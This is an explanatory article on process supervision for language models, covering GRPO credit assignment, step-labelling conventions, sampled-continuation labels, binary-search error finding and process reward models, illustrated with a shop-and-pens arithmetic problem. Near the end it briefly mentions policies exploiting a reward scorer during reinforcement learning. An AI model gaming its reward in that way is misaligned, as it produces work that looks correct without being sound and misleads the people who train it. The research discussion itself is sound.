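# Supervising and correcting intermediate reasoning steps when training language models

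## What the final answer tells a model about its steps

Process supervision trains language models using feedback on individual reasoning steps. Outcome supervision, which is more common, uses only the final result. A program compares the answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs tests on a piece of code, and gives the whole attempt one mark. These marks are easy to produce, and reinforcement learning on them has made language models much better at mathematics and programming. But a solution of 200 lines can have 150 sound ones and still end in a wrong answer, and a single mark does not distinguish the sound lines from the faulty ones.

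### How a model writes, and how training changes what it writes

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each point the model takes in the question and everything written so far, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling program draws one token from that distribution and appends it, and the cycle repeats until the model emits an end marker or reaches a length limit. In reinforcement learning this distribution is the *policy*, with the symbol $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. One complete attempt at a problem, sampled from the policy, is a *rollout*. For a problem $x$ and a rollout $y$ with tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, the log-probability of the rollout is a sum over its tokens:

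$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the *prefix*, the text before token $t$. The text after a given point is the *suffix*.

Training changes $\theta$ so that some tokens become more probable in their context. Others become less probable, since the probabilities must sum to one. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of a text that somebody has chosen, such as a worked solution. Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own rollouts and raises or lowers their probability according to a reward. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, wrote both as one kind of update, which for a single text is

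$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_t c_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in which a small parameter change raises that token's log-probability fastest. The coefficient $c_t$ scales the update, and a negative coefficient reverses it. SFT uses a coefficient of 1 on every token. In reinforcement learning the coefficient comes from the reward, so supervising steps means deciding which $c_t$ each token should get.

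The source of the text matters too. Text is *on-policy* if the current policy produced it and *off-policy* if it came from a person, another model or an older version of the policy. Shao and colleagues compared the two by fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model only on rollouts with correct answers. Sampling the rollouts from the current model or from the starting model gave similar results early in training. Later, when the two models had diverged, sampling from the current model was clearly better.

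A standard measure of such drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of two distributions' probabilities on samples from one of them:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they agree. If the policy gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 where a reference model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence of the policy from the reference is about 0.23, while the divergence in the other direction is about 0.31. Many training set-ups subtract a multiple of this quantity from the reward to keep the policy near a reference model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) left this penalty out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They argued that it mainly keeps the policy where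 a learned reward model is still accurate, and that a rule that checks answers stays accurate however the policy changes.

### Two attempts at one problem

A shop buys 12 boxes of 8 pens, gives away 15 pens and sells the rest at 3 dollars each. How much money does it take in? The correct steps are 12×8=96, 96−15=81 and 81×3=243. The two rollouts below go wrong.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Final answer |
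|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt A | 12×8=96 | 96−15=71 | 71×3=213 | wrong |
| Attempt B | 12×8=86 | 86−15=81 | 81×3=243 | right |

In attempt A, the first step is correct but the subtraction is wrong. In attempt B, the product and the subtraction are both wrong, but the two errors cancel. Under outcome supervision, A earns 0 and B earns 1. Process supervision would attach a signal to each step, and could mark the *first error*, the earliest wrong step, at step 2 in A and step 1 in B. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which steps caused an attempt to succeed or fail.

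Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that Shao and colleagues introduced, compares several rollouts of the same problem. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts, collects their rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, and computes for each rollout an *advantage*, a measure of how much better it did than the group. In the simpler version the advantage is

$$A_i = r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)$$

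and with outcome rewards this one number serves as the coefficient for every token of rollout $i$. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derived this uniformity from the basic theory: the only reward arrives at the end, so the total reward still to come is the same at every position in the rollout.

Suppose the group has four rollouts, made up of A, B and two more failures. One of the new failures contains 12×8=96 and 96×3=288, which leaves out the pens given away. The other contains 12×8=96, 96−15=81 and 81+3=84. Only B has the right answer, so the mean reward is 0.25. Every token in B gets +0.75, and every token in the other three gets −0.25. The correct product 96 appears three times with −0.25 and the false product 86 appears once with +0.75, so this update makes the policy more likely to write that 12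 times 8 is 86.

The original GRPO formula also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

When rewards are 0 or 1 and $k$ of the $G$ rollouts in a group are correct, the standard deviation of the rewards is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. For a group of four, this gives the following values.

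| Correct rollouts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage without division (correct / failed) | Advantage with division (correct / failed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – / 0 | – / 0 by convention |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +0.75 / −0.25 | +1.73 / −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.500 | +0.50 / −0.50 | +1.00 / −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.25 / −0.75 | +0.58 / −1.73 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 / – | 0 by convention / – |

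Liu and colleagues objected to the division because it gives extra weight to problems that the policy almost always or almost never solves, and they dropped it in a variant named Dr. GRPO. Bay and Yearick (2026) calculated the size of this effect in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. The total update for a problem is proportional to the standard deviation with the division and to its square without it. In both cases the update is largest when half the group's rollouts succeed. If only one in sixteen succeeds, the update is about 48% of that maximum with the division and 23% without. The extra weight is not clearly a defect. In a simulation that represented the policy's skill at each problem with a single adjustable number, the hardest quarter of problems reached a mean solve rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without. The simulation didn't use a language model,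 so it is weak evidence about real training. The choice makes little difference to credit assignment, since the division rescales every step in a rollout by the same factor.

### What averaging over many rollouts repairs

The pen example is a small, unfavorable sample. Over very many attempts, the false product 86 would earn a lower average reward than 96, because it would lead to the right answer only when a second mistake canceled the first. Mishra and colleagues state that the reward of one rollout is an unbiased but very noisy estimate of the value of each token in it. An answer-only signal does eventually separate good steps from bad ones, but it needs many samples.

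Some of this sorting happens inside a single group. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, proved that when several rollouts begin with identical tokens, GRPO's update is the same as if those shared tokens had received the average reward of the rollouts containing them. The proof assumes one update per batch and a loss that weights all tokens equally. If B in the group above is replaced with a fully correct rollout, all four attempts open with 12×8=96. That step gets one push of +0.75 and three of −0.25, which cancel, so this correct first step is not punished. Two of the four continue with 96−15=81, and one of those two succeeds, so the correct subtraction gets a net push upwards.

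Sullivan and Koller found that such overlaps were common when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with groups of 6 and of 36 rollouts. However, the text must match exactly. If two rollouts reach 96 in different words, they share nothing after their wording diverges, and the later steps of each are judged only by its own final mark.

Averaging also doesn't correct for faulty reasoning that regularly reaches the right answer. *FAPO* (2025) had Qwen3-32B read correct rollouts from various language models, and it judged 20% to 40% of them to contain unreliable reasoning. In a simulation of training, the share stayed near 30% while accuracy rose. The judging model's errors affect these percentages, but the pattern is expected when a reward treats B like a sound solution. *FAPO* also found that flawed successes help a model early in training, when it has few sound ones to learn from, and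 hold it back later. Few real cases are as simple as two slips that cancel. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) lists answers that appear without any valid derivation, assumptions that the model never verified, and operations whose preconditions it ignored.

### When every attempt fails

If all four attempts at the pen problem end in a wrong answer, the mean reward is 0 and so is every advantage. The group then contributes nothing to the update, apart from any KL penalty, whether the attempts failed at the first line or the last. Every advantage is also 0 when all four succeed, but this matters less because the policy already solves the problem.

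For a policy that solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts gives no signal with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with solve rates for Llama-3.1-8B over 64 attempts each. Groups of four would give no signal on 59% of problems, groups of eight on 44%, and groups of sixty-four on 17%. These figures are calculated from recorded solve rates, not measured in a training run, and they include groups in which every attempt is correct. On harder problems, groups are more likely to fail entirely. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) report in *InT* that on a selection of Olympiad-level problems, more than 80% of groups contained no success at the start of training. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of a hard problem set within 16 attempts (*pass@16*).

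*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 across training checkpoints between the model's performance and the share of problems on which every rollout fails. A weaker model fails more often anyway, so the correlation cannot show that losing the training signal from those problems holds the model back.

The zero comes from subtracting the group's mean, and other formulas avoid it. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes a fixed advantage of +1 for a correct rollout and −1 for a failed one. A group of failures then produces an update, and on average a small step in that direction raises the chance that at least one later attempt succeeds. But this formula still doesn't distinguish correct steps from faulty ones, so the correct product in A gets −1 along with the faulty subtraction.

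### Why length and difficulty make it worse

A policy that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors and no recovery from mistakes, completes a 100-step solution about 37% of the time and a 300-step solution about 5% of the time. At a 5% success rate, about two-thirds of groups of eight rollouts contain no success. Real policies sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, so these numbers only illustrate how a small error rate per step makes successful rollouts scarce.

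Longer solutions also dilute the remaining signal. A right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit of information, and GRPO spreads it over three steps in the pen problem and over hundreds in a long proof. Yang and colleagues point out that failed attempts tend to be longer, citing earlier work in which failures ran 10,000 to 15,000 tokens longer than successes, and that the first error often comes well into the text, after much correct work. The original GRPO loss also divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens gets half the penalty per token of one with 1,000. Liu and colleagues argue that this biases the policy toward longer wrong answers.

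A negative advantage also does not indicate what should replace the step it discourages. Lowering the probability of 71 after "96−15=" frees some probability for other tokens, but the update does not direct it towards 81. The policy will probably still sample 81 in a three-line sum, but in a hard proof it may almost never sample the right next step, and penalizing wrong steps, however often, is then unlikely to produce it.

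Researchers have responded in three ways. The first is to score each step, so that 12×8=96 earns credit even inside attempt A. This requires a person or a model able to judge each line, and the first comparisons of step labels with answer labels date from 2022 and 2023. The second is to train on the failed attempt, mistake included, and try to get more out of it than a uniform penalty. The third is to repair the attempt by keeping 12×8=96, replacing the faulty subtraction with 96−15=81, discarding the steps after it and letting the policy continue from there. A repair supplies the correct step, which the penalty does not, but a person or a model has to find the error and know how to correct it.

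## Labelling individual steps

Step labels can come from people, from sampled continuations of a solution, or from a model that judges the solution. Whoever creates the labels must first decide where one step ends and the next begins, what makes a step wrong, and whether to continue labelling after the first mistake. The same line can have opposite labels in two datasets that differ on these points.

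### Where to cut a solution

The simplest way to divide a solution into steps is to split it at line breaks. This works well on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose solutions put each step on its own line. Elsewhere, the amount of reasoning per line varies a lot. One line may only introduce the total, while another contains an equation, a rearrangement and a substitution. A single label on the longer line can't show which part is wrong.

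Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, let any run of consecutive tokens count as a step. They aimed for about 16 pieces per solution, so they stopped splitting once a piece was shorter than one-sixteenth of the average solution length. They had noticed that many line-based steps in an earlier dataset were not coherent units, and they hypothesized that a scoring model can learn without coherent steps. Their pieces were about as long as line-based steps, so the experiment provides little evidence about much shorter or longer pieces.

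Arbitrary cuts work well when labelling relies on a model continuing the text from the cut, because a language model can continue from any token. They are a poor fit for human annotators, because a piece can end before its claim is complete. If a piece ends at "96−15=7", for example, an annotator would have to guess whether another digit follows.

### What counts as wrong

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, had annotators look for the first "major mistake", meaning a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo before reaching the right answer. The second condition also covers some true statements, such as "96×3=288" in the pen problem, which the solver would have to undo because it ignores the pens given away.

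*VersaPRM* (2025), which covers scoring steps in subjects beyond mathematics, uses a written rubric with the grades GOOD, OK and BAD. A GOOD step is correct, easy to verify, consistent with the steps before it and headed in a reasonable direction. It may still lead nowhere, as long as the approach was logical, so the rubric is more lenient about dead ends than Uesato and colleagues were. An OK step is correct but redundant, or adds little. A step that takes long calculations or obscure references to check is graded BAD, the same as a false step, even if it is true. This would be a serious drawback in advanced mathematics.

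*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A program can estimate this without evaluating the step's content, but the label then depends on which model continues the solution from that step.

### After the first error

Step 3 of attempt A is 71×3=213. The multiplication is correct, but 71 is the wrong number of pens. An annotator who judges only the multiplication will mark the step good, and one who judges whether the solution is still on course will mark it bad. Published datasets use different rules for such steps.

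| Convention | 12×8=96 | 96−15=71 | 71×3=213 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge each step by its own logic | good | bad | good |
| Judge whether all steps so far are correct | good | bad | bad |
| Stop at the first error | good | bad | no label |

Uesato and colleagues used the second convention. Their annotators marked only the first major mistake, and every later step automatically counted as incorrect. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues used the third for PRM800K, the dataset of 800,000 human step labels they published with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Stopping at the first mistake saves the annotators' time, and they don't have to decide how to label steps like 71×3. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues also reduce the label of a whole solution to the position of its first error, because the correctness of a step may become ambiguous after that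 point.

The drawback is that a solution can recover from an error. Suppose attempt A had continued with "wait, 96−15 is 81" and then 81×3=243. The second convention would label both of these lines incorrect, and the third would leave them unlabelled. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, object to the PRM800K convention because current reasoning models often notice and revise their own mistakes. The *VersaPRM* rubric avoids the problem by allowing a step that corrects an earlier error to be labelled GOOD.

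Gan and colleagues instead treat the solution as being in one of two states, valid or containing an unresolved error. For each step $t$ their model predicts a *break* probability $\alpha_t$, the chance that the step spoils a valid solution, and a *repair* probability $\beta_t$, the chance that it fixes a spoiled one. If $p_t$ is the probability that the solution is valid after step $t$, then

$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

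In an example with invented numbers, $p_1$ is 0.98 after the correct product. The faulty subtraction has a break probability of 0.95 and a repair probability of 0.05, so $p_2$ falls to 0.05. If the next line corrects the subtraction, with a break probability of 0.02 and a repair probability of 0.90, $p_3$ rises to about 0.90. Gan and colleagues trained on a fifth of PRM800K and a larger set of solutions labelled only by outcome. Since PRM800K has no labels after the first error, the model must learn to recognize repairs mainly from the outcome labels.

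### Human labels

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first large comparison of step labels with answer labels, using GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter language model. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the model's first major mistake. Because their budget was small, the team collected labels only for problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, with three sampled solutions for each. After cleaning, the dataset contained 9,856 step labels across 1,560 solutions to 530 problems.

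They measured two kinds of error. *Final-answer error* is the share of problems with a wrong final answer. *Trace error*, or reasoning error, is the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step, so attempt B would count towards it but attempt A would not. Annotators checked 200 solutions with correct answers from each model.

Some models learned by SFT on complete worked solutions. Uesato and colleagues count this as process supervision because the solutions demonstrate each step. Other models started from a prompt with five worked examples, then trained on their own solutions that had reached the right answer. Each model wrote 96 solutions to every test problem. The final answer came from either a majority vote or a vote weighted by a scoring model trained on answer labels or step labels.

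| Training of the solver | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions (SFT) | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | scorer trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions (SFT) | scorer trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions (SFT) | scorer trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

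Training the solver only on final answers came close to SFT in final-answer accuracy but left many more reasoning errors. For example, one solution reached the right number of face masks by stating that there are two days in a day. Starting from the SFT model, further reinforcement learning against a scorer reduced final-answer error to 12.7% with the answer-trained scorer and 12.9% with the step-trained one, with trace errors of 3.4% and 3.8%, respectively.

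The two scorers performed about equally well, probably because the one trained on answers also learned to judge steps. Uesato and colleagues found that its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Averaging over many solutions teaches a scorer, like a policy, to prefer 12×8=96 to 12×8=86. Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognizing a correct step is easier for the scorer than working out the final answer itself. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where a bad step more often helps produce a good-looking result.

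The annotators often disagreed, even on grade-school problems. For the SFT model with majority voting, the trace error was 4.8% if both annotators had to find a mistake and 18.0% if one was enough. They agreed on only about a quarter of the solutions that at least one of them faulted. These solutions all had correct final answers, which probably makes mistakes harder to notice. The team also discarded about 20% of its training labels, because some annotators agreed too little with the others and some problems were ambiguous. Differences of about one percentage point in the trace-error column are therefore not meaningful.

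Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, worked on a larger scale and with harder problems. Annotators labelled each step as good, neutral or bad in solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written for MATH, a set of competition problems. The team used *active selection*, choosing the solutions whose labels were expected to improve the scorer most. They favored solutions that had wrong answers but that the current scorer rated highly, because these must contain a mistake the scorer had missed. A random sample would include many solutions that the scorer already judged correctly. Lightman and colleagues report that active selection made process supervision significantly more effective. However, because the solutions are not a random sample, the share of wrong steps in such a dataset does not show how often the model makes mistakes.

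*Let's Verify Step by Step* tested a scorer trained on step labels by best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N solutions to a problem and the scorer picks one. On a representative subset of 500 MATH test problems, the scorer picked a correct solution for 78%, clearly outperforming a scorer trained on final answers.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The best-known result from Uesato and colleagues, that answer labels are about as good as step labels, comes from comparing two ways of training the solver. People often cite Lightman and colleagues for the opposite finding, but that study compares two scorers. Uesato and colleagues also compared two scorers, with final-answer errors of 14.8% and 14.1% (the last two rows of the table).

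That comparison was unlikely to reveal any advantage of step labels. The step-trained scorer started from the answer-trained scorer's parameters and then learned from only 1,560 solutions at a low learning rate, so the two were bound to be similar. PRM800K has about 80 times as many step labels.

The difficulty of the problems may also matter. *Math-Shepherd* compared the two kinds of scorer on both datasets, using automatic step labels. When they chose among 256 solutions by a 70-billion-parameter model, the step-trained scorer was ahead by 1.4 percentage points on GSM8K (93.2% against 91.8%) and by 4.1 on MATH (44.5% against 40.4%). The paper suggests that GSM8K solutions are short enough for answer labels to suffice. However, the step-trained scorer made 17% fewer errors on GSM8K and only 7% fewer on MATH, so its relative advantage was larger on the easier problems. The number of labels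 and the shared starting point explain the apparent conflict better than difficulty does.

The studies don't conflict about reasoning errors. Uesato and colleagues found that keeping trace error low requires either step-level feedback or a scorer that has learned to imitate such feedback.

### Labels from sampled continuations

*Math-Shepherd* replaced the annotators with a language model called the *completer*. To label a step, the completer takes the problem and the solution up to and including that step, and writes $N$ different continuations. A program compares each final answer $a_j$ with the known answer $a^*$. The soft label is the share of successes, and the hard label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds:

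$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*] \qquad\qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if some } a_j = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose that the completer writes eight continuations from each prefix of attempt A, with the following results.

| Prefix ends with | Successes | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12×8=96 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | good |
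| 96−15=71 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | good |
| 71×3=213 | 0 of 8 | 0 | bad |

After the wrong subtraction, one continuation corrected the error and reached 243. Because of that single success, the hard rule labels 96−15=71 as good. The first error then appears to be the multiplication, although that step is valid. The soft label is more informative because it drops sharply at the faulty step.

Luo and colleagues justify the hard rule by arguing that a prefix should count as correct if logical reasoning from it can reach the right answer, and they disregard false positives. The argument fails whenever a continuation corrects an earlier mistake or makes another that cancels it. In attempt B, almost any continuation after 86−15=81 will multiply 81 by 3 and reach 243, so the prefix gets a good label under both estimates, although both of its steps are false.

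The hard rule also makes the opposite mistake. If the completer succeeds from a prefix with probability $p$, the rule labels the prefix good with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. The next table applies this formula to a wrong step that the completer sometimes recovers from and to a correct step in a problem that it rarely solves.

| Step | Success per continuation | Labelled good, N=4 | Labelled good, N=8 | Labelled good, N=16 |
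|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but recoverable | 12.5% | 41% | 66% | 88% |
| Correct, in a hard problem | 5% | 19% | 34% | 56% |

With more continuations, more of the correct steps are labelled correct, but so are more of the wrong ones. In this example the wrong step has the higher success rate, so no threshold on the soft label would separate the two correctly either. To reduce both kinds of mistake, Luo and colleagues discarded problems that were too hard or too easy for their model.

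*Math-Shepherd* compared its automatic labels with human labels for 160 steps from GSM8K. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, hard labels were 86% accurate at four continuations and less accurate with more, which the paper attributes to false positives. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones as the number of continuations grew. Even so, scorers trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well. On a small test set of their own, however, Luo and colleagues found that a scorer trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for one trained on hard labels.

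The 86% may be too optimistic for new problems. A completer that had not been trained on the questions in the check produced markedly worse labels, and the authors concluded that a completer should be trained on the questions first. The check also covers only grade-school arithmetic.

The method is cheaper than human annotation but still needs a lot of computation. At eight continuations per step, a ten-step solution needs 80, and the *Math-Shepherd* dataset has about 440,000 solutions. The method also requires a known answer for every problem. For agents that act in software or on the web, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, so researchers estimate this from eventual outcomes.

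On MATH, scorers trained on these automatic labels outperformed scorers trained on PRM800K when both judged solutions by Llama models. This does not show that the automatic labels are more accurate, because the two datasets also differed in size and source. The automatically labelled dataset was four times as large as PRM800K, and its solutions came from models similar to those in the test, while the PRM800K solutions came from GPT-4.

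### Finding the first error by binary search

If only the first error matters, checking every prefix wastes computation. OmegaPRM, the method of Luo and colleagues, starts in the middle of a wrong solution. If at least one continuation from there succeeds, the method treats the first half as correct and searches the second half for the error. If none succeeds, it searches the first half. It keeps halving the remaining part in this way until a single step is left. For 16 steps and eight continuations per check, this takes four checks and 32 continuations, against 128 for checking every prefix. With $M$ steps and $k$ continuations per check, the number of continuations grows as $k \log M$ instead of $kM$.

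Each decision uses the same any-success rule, and a mistake at an early check permanently confines the search to the wrong half of the steps. If the method checks attempt A after step 2, it finds the one lucky continuation, treats the first two steps as correct and labels 71×3=213 as the first error. Checking every prefix at least produces soft labels, where a researcher could notice the drop at step 2.

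*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) shortens the search further. In a sample of 22,000 wrong solutions, the position of the first error correlated strongly with the problem's difficulty. The method therefore estimates difficulty first and starts searching where an error is likely. In the paper's example, it finds an error at the third step with two checks instead of three.

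OmegaPRM also stores its continuations in a tree and reuses them. A continuation that fails becomes a new wrong solution to search, and it shares its opening with the earlier ones. The method prefers wrong continuations from prefixes that usually succeed, because these contain mistakes that the model could have avoided. The preference for a continuation $r$ from a prefix $s$ is

$$Q(s,r) = \alpha^{1-\mathrm{MC}(s)} \cdot \beta^{\,\mathrm{len}(r)/L}$$

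where $\mathrm{MC}(s)$ is the soft label of the prefix, $\mathrm{len}(r)$ is the length of the continuation in tokens, and the constants are $\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=0.9$ and $L=500$. A failed continuation of 500 tokens from a prefix with a soft label of 0.875 gets a value of 0.83, and one from a prefix with 0.125 gets 0.49. The method adds a bonus for prefixes that it has rarely visited. This is the same idea as active selection with human annotators, except that the completer's success rate takes the place of the scorer's opinion.

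With the same amount of computation, checking every prefix produced 200,000 labels and OmegaPRM produced 15 million, of which Luo and colleagues used 1.5 million. Binary search over 16 pieces cuts the number of checks by a factor of four, so most of the 75-fold gain must come from something else, presumably reusing continuations. The 75-fold gain doesn't measure the labels' accuracy.

Gemini Pro's accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 51% to 69.4%. Most of the gain came from sampling 64 solutions, since a plain majority vote reached 67.2%. Weighting the vote with a scorer gave 67.6% when the scorer was trained on PRM800K and 69.4% when it was trained on OmegaPRM labels. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are noisy and that the effect of the noise on the scorer is uncertain.

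### Labels from a model that reads the solution

A language model can also label the steps. It reads the problem and the solution and judges each step, often using written criteria like those of *VersaPRM*. This takes one reading of the solution instead of eight continuations per step, and it doesn't strictly need a known answer. A good judge can mark 96−15=71 wrong no matter how many continuations recover from it, and can fault attempt B even though its answer is right. Judges typically err by accepting a plausible step they cannot properly check or rejecting an unfamiliar one that is correct. Luo and colleagues (2024) cited earlier work that had found language models unsuitable for verifying mathematics. Judges have improved since then, but labelling more solutions doesn't correct for the kinds of error a judge cannot detect.

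*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), by the team behind the Qwen models, combines the two automatic sources of labels. The first counts a step as wrong only if none of eight continuations reaches the right answer. The second is a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that judges every solution step by step. *Consensus filtering* keeps only the examples on which both sources agree, and the team trained scorers with 7 and 72 billion parameters on these examples.

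In Attempt A, the continuations make 96−15=71 look good but a competent judge marks it wrong, so the filter removes the example and its false label. It would usually remove Attempt B too, because the continuations succeed but the judge objects. The remaining data therefore contain fewer errors that a model can recover from, which are among the errors a scorer most needs to recognize. A false label still survives the filter if the judge overlooks a false step and some continuation happens to succeed after it.

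Some steps can be checked more strictly. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* points to recent work that uses formal verification tools to label steps for training a verifier. These tools apply fixed rules, so persuasive wording cannot make them accept a false claim. A calculator, the simplest such tool, would reject 12×8=86. But it would accept 96×3=288 and 71×3=213, because it checks only the arithmetic, not whether the numbers fit the problem. Formal tools are therefore most useful when the whole problem has a formal statement.

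### Training a scorer without labels

Gadetsky and colleagues train a scorer with neither step labels nor known answers. Their method uses the probabilities that an ordinary language model assigns to correctness marks. They write a solution with a plus sign after each step up to a supposed first error and a minus sign after the error itself, and then read off how probable the model finds these marks. If $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step $t$, the score for a first error at step $j$ is

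$$S(j) = \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+ + \log p_j^-$$

For a solution without errors, every step gets a plus and the last term disappears. Suppose a model assigns plus a probability of 0.95 after 12×8=96, 0.30 after 96−15=71, and 0.40 after 71×3=213 if both earlier steps have a plus. Multiplying the relevant probabilities gives 0.05 for a first error at step 1, 0.665 at step 2, 0.171 at step 3, and 0.114 for no error, so step 2 is the best guess for the first error.

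Used this way, the model is a judge that answers in probabilities instead of words. Gadetsky and colleagues improve on this by scoring several solutions together in one long text, so that the marks on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. They then train a copy of the same model, with a small network added to produce step scores, to choose error positions with a high joint score. However, if every solution in the batch has the same error position, the repetition leads the model to give the marks a very high probability whether or not they are right. Gadetsky and colleagues added a correction for this, as well as a term in the training objective that keeps the scorer from settling on one position too early.

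The new scorer was trained on the solutions in PRM800K with the human labels removed. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight H200 processors, compared with 4.25 hours for a scorer trained on the labels, so it avoids human annotation for little extra computing time. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error, the new scorer was up to 15 percentage points more accurate than the same base model judging each solution separately. It outperformed majority voting by up to 6.9 points when choosing among 256 solutions from a small Llama model, and was comparable to scorers trained on human labels when choosing among eight. As a reward in reinforcement learning, it was less prone to exploitation by the policy than a scorer trained on the human labels, though not immune.

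The 15 and 6.9 points are the best cases, and the method depends more on human effort than the word "unsupervised" suggests. The base model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, had already learned a great deal of mathematics, although according to Gadetsky and colleagues its later training included no labels for the correctness of steps. The scorer learns about errors only from that model's judgments. Joint scoring can make these judgments more consistent, but if the model gives a high probability to a plus after a false step in every context, training will teach the scorer to approve the step.

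## Training and testing a model that scores steps

A process reward model (PRM) reads a problem and a solution and gives a score after each step. Depending on the model, the score is either the probability that the step is correct or the probability that the solution will reach the right answer from there. Researchers also call the second kind a *value model*. The difference affects how to train the model, combine its scores and test it.

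### Correct so far, or likely to succeed

In the table below, the chances after 96 and 71 in attempt A are the soft labels from the eight sampled continuations. The other two are assumed.

| Text so far | Correct so far? | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 12×8=96 | yes | 0.875 |
| 12×8=96, 96−15=71 | no | 0.125 |
| 12×8=96, 96−15=71, "wait, that is 81" | yes, after a repair | 0.95 |
| 12×8=86, 86−15=81 | no | 0.95 |

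A policy that rechecks every line might recover from the error 96−15=71 in seven of eight attempts instead of one, but the subtraction would still be incorrect.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* reserves the name PRM for models that score whether the current step is correct. By that definition, a model trained on labels from sampled continuations is a value model, even if its developers call it a PRM, because it estimates the chance of success from that step. That estimate is the right score for choosing which unfinished solution to continue, but finding a mistake requires a score for correctness.

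### One loss for each step

The usual scorer is a classifier built from a pretrained language model. Its developers replace the output layer, which assigns probabilities to tokens, with a small network that produces a single number. They read this number at the last token of each step. If $q_t$ is the predicted probability that step $t$ is correct and $y_t$ is its label, 1 or 0, the cross-entropy loss for a solution is

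$$L = -\sum_t \left[\, y_t \log q_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-q_t) \,\right]$$

If a scorer gives 0.9 to the correct step 12×8=96 and 0.4 to the incorrect step 96−15=71, the loss with labels that stop at the first error is $-\log 0.9 - \log 0.6$, or about 0.62. If it had given the incorrect step 0.8, that step alone would have added 1.61 to the loss. *The Lessons*, a paper from the Qwen team, used the squared difference between score and label for soft labels.

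The team found little difference between hard and soft labels on its raw data of 3 million examples. After consensus filtering cut the data to 1.5 million, hard labels did much better. The team attributes this to noise, which had hidden the difference in the raw data. The result also fits the distinction above, because a judging model has agreed with the filtered hard labels about which steps are correct, while soft labels still measure the chance of success.

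### Losses that connect the steps

The classifier reads all the earlier text when it scores a step, but its loss treats each step separately, so the loss doesn't require the scores within a solution to be consistent with one another.

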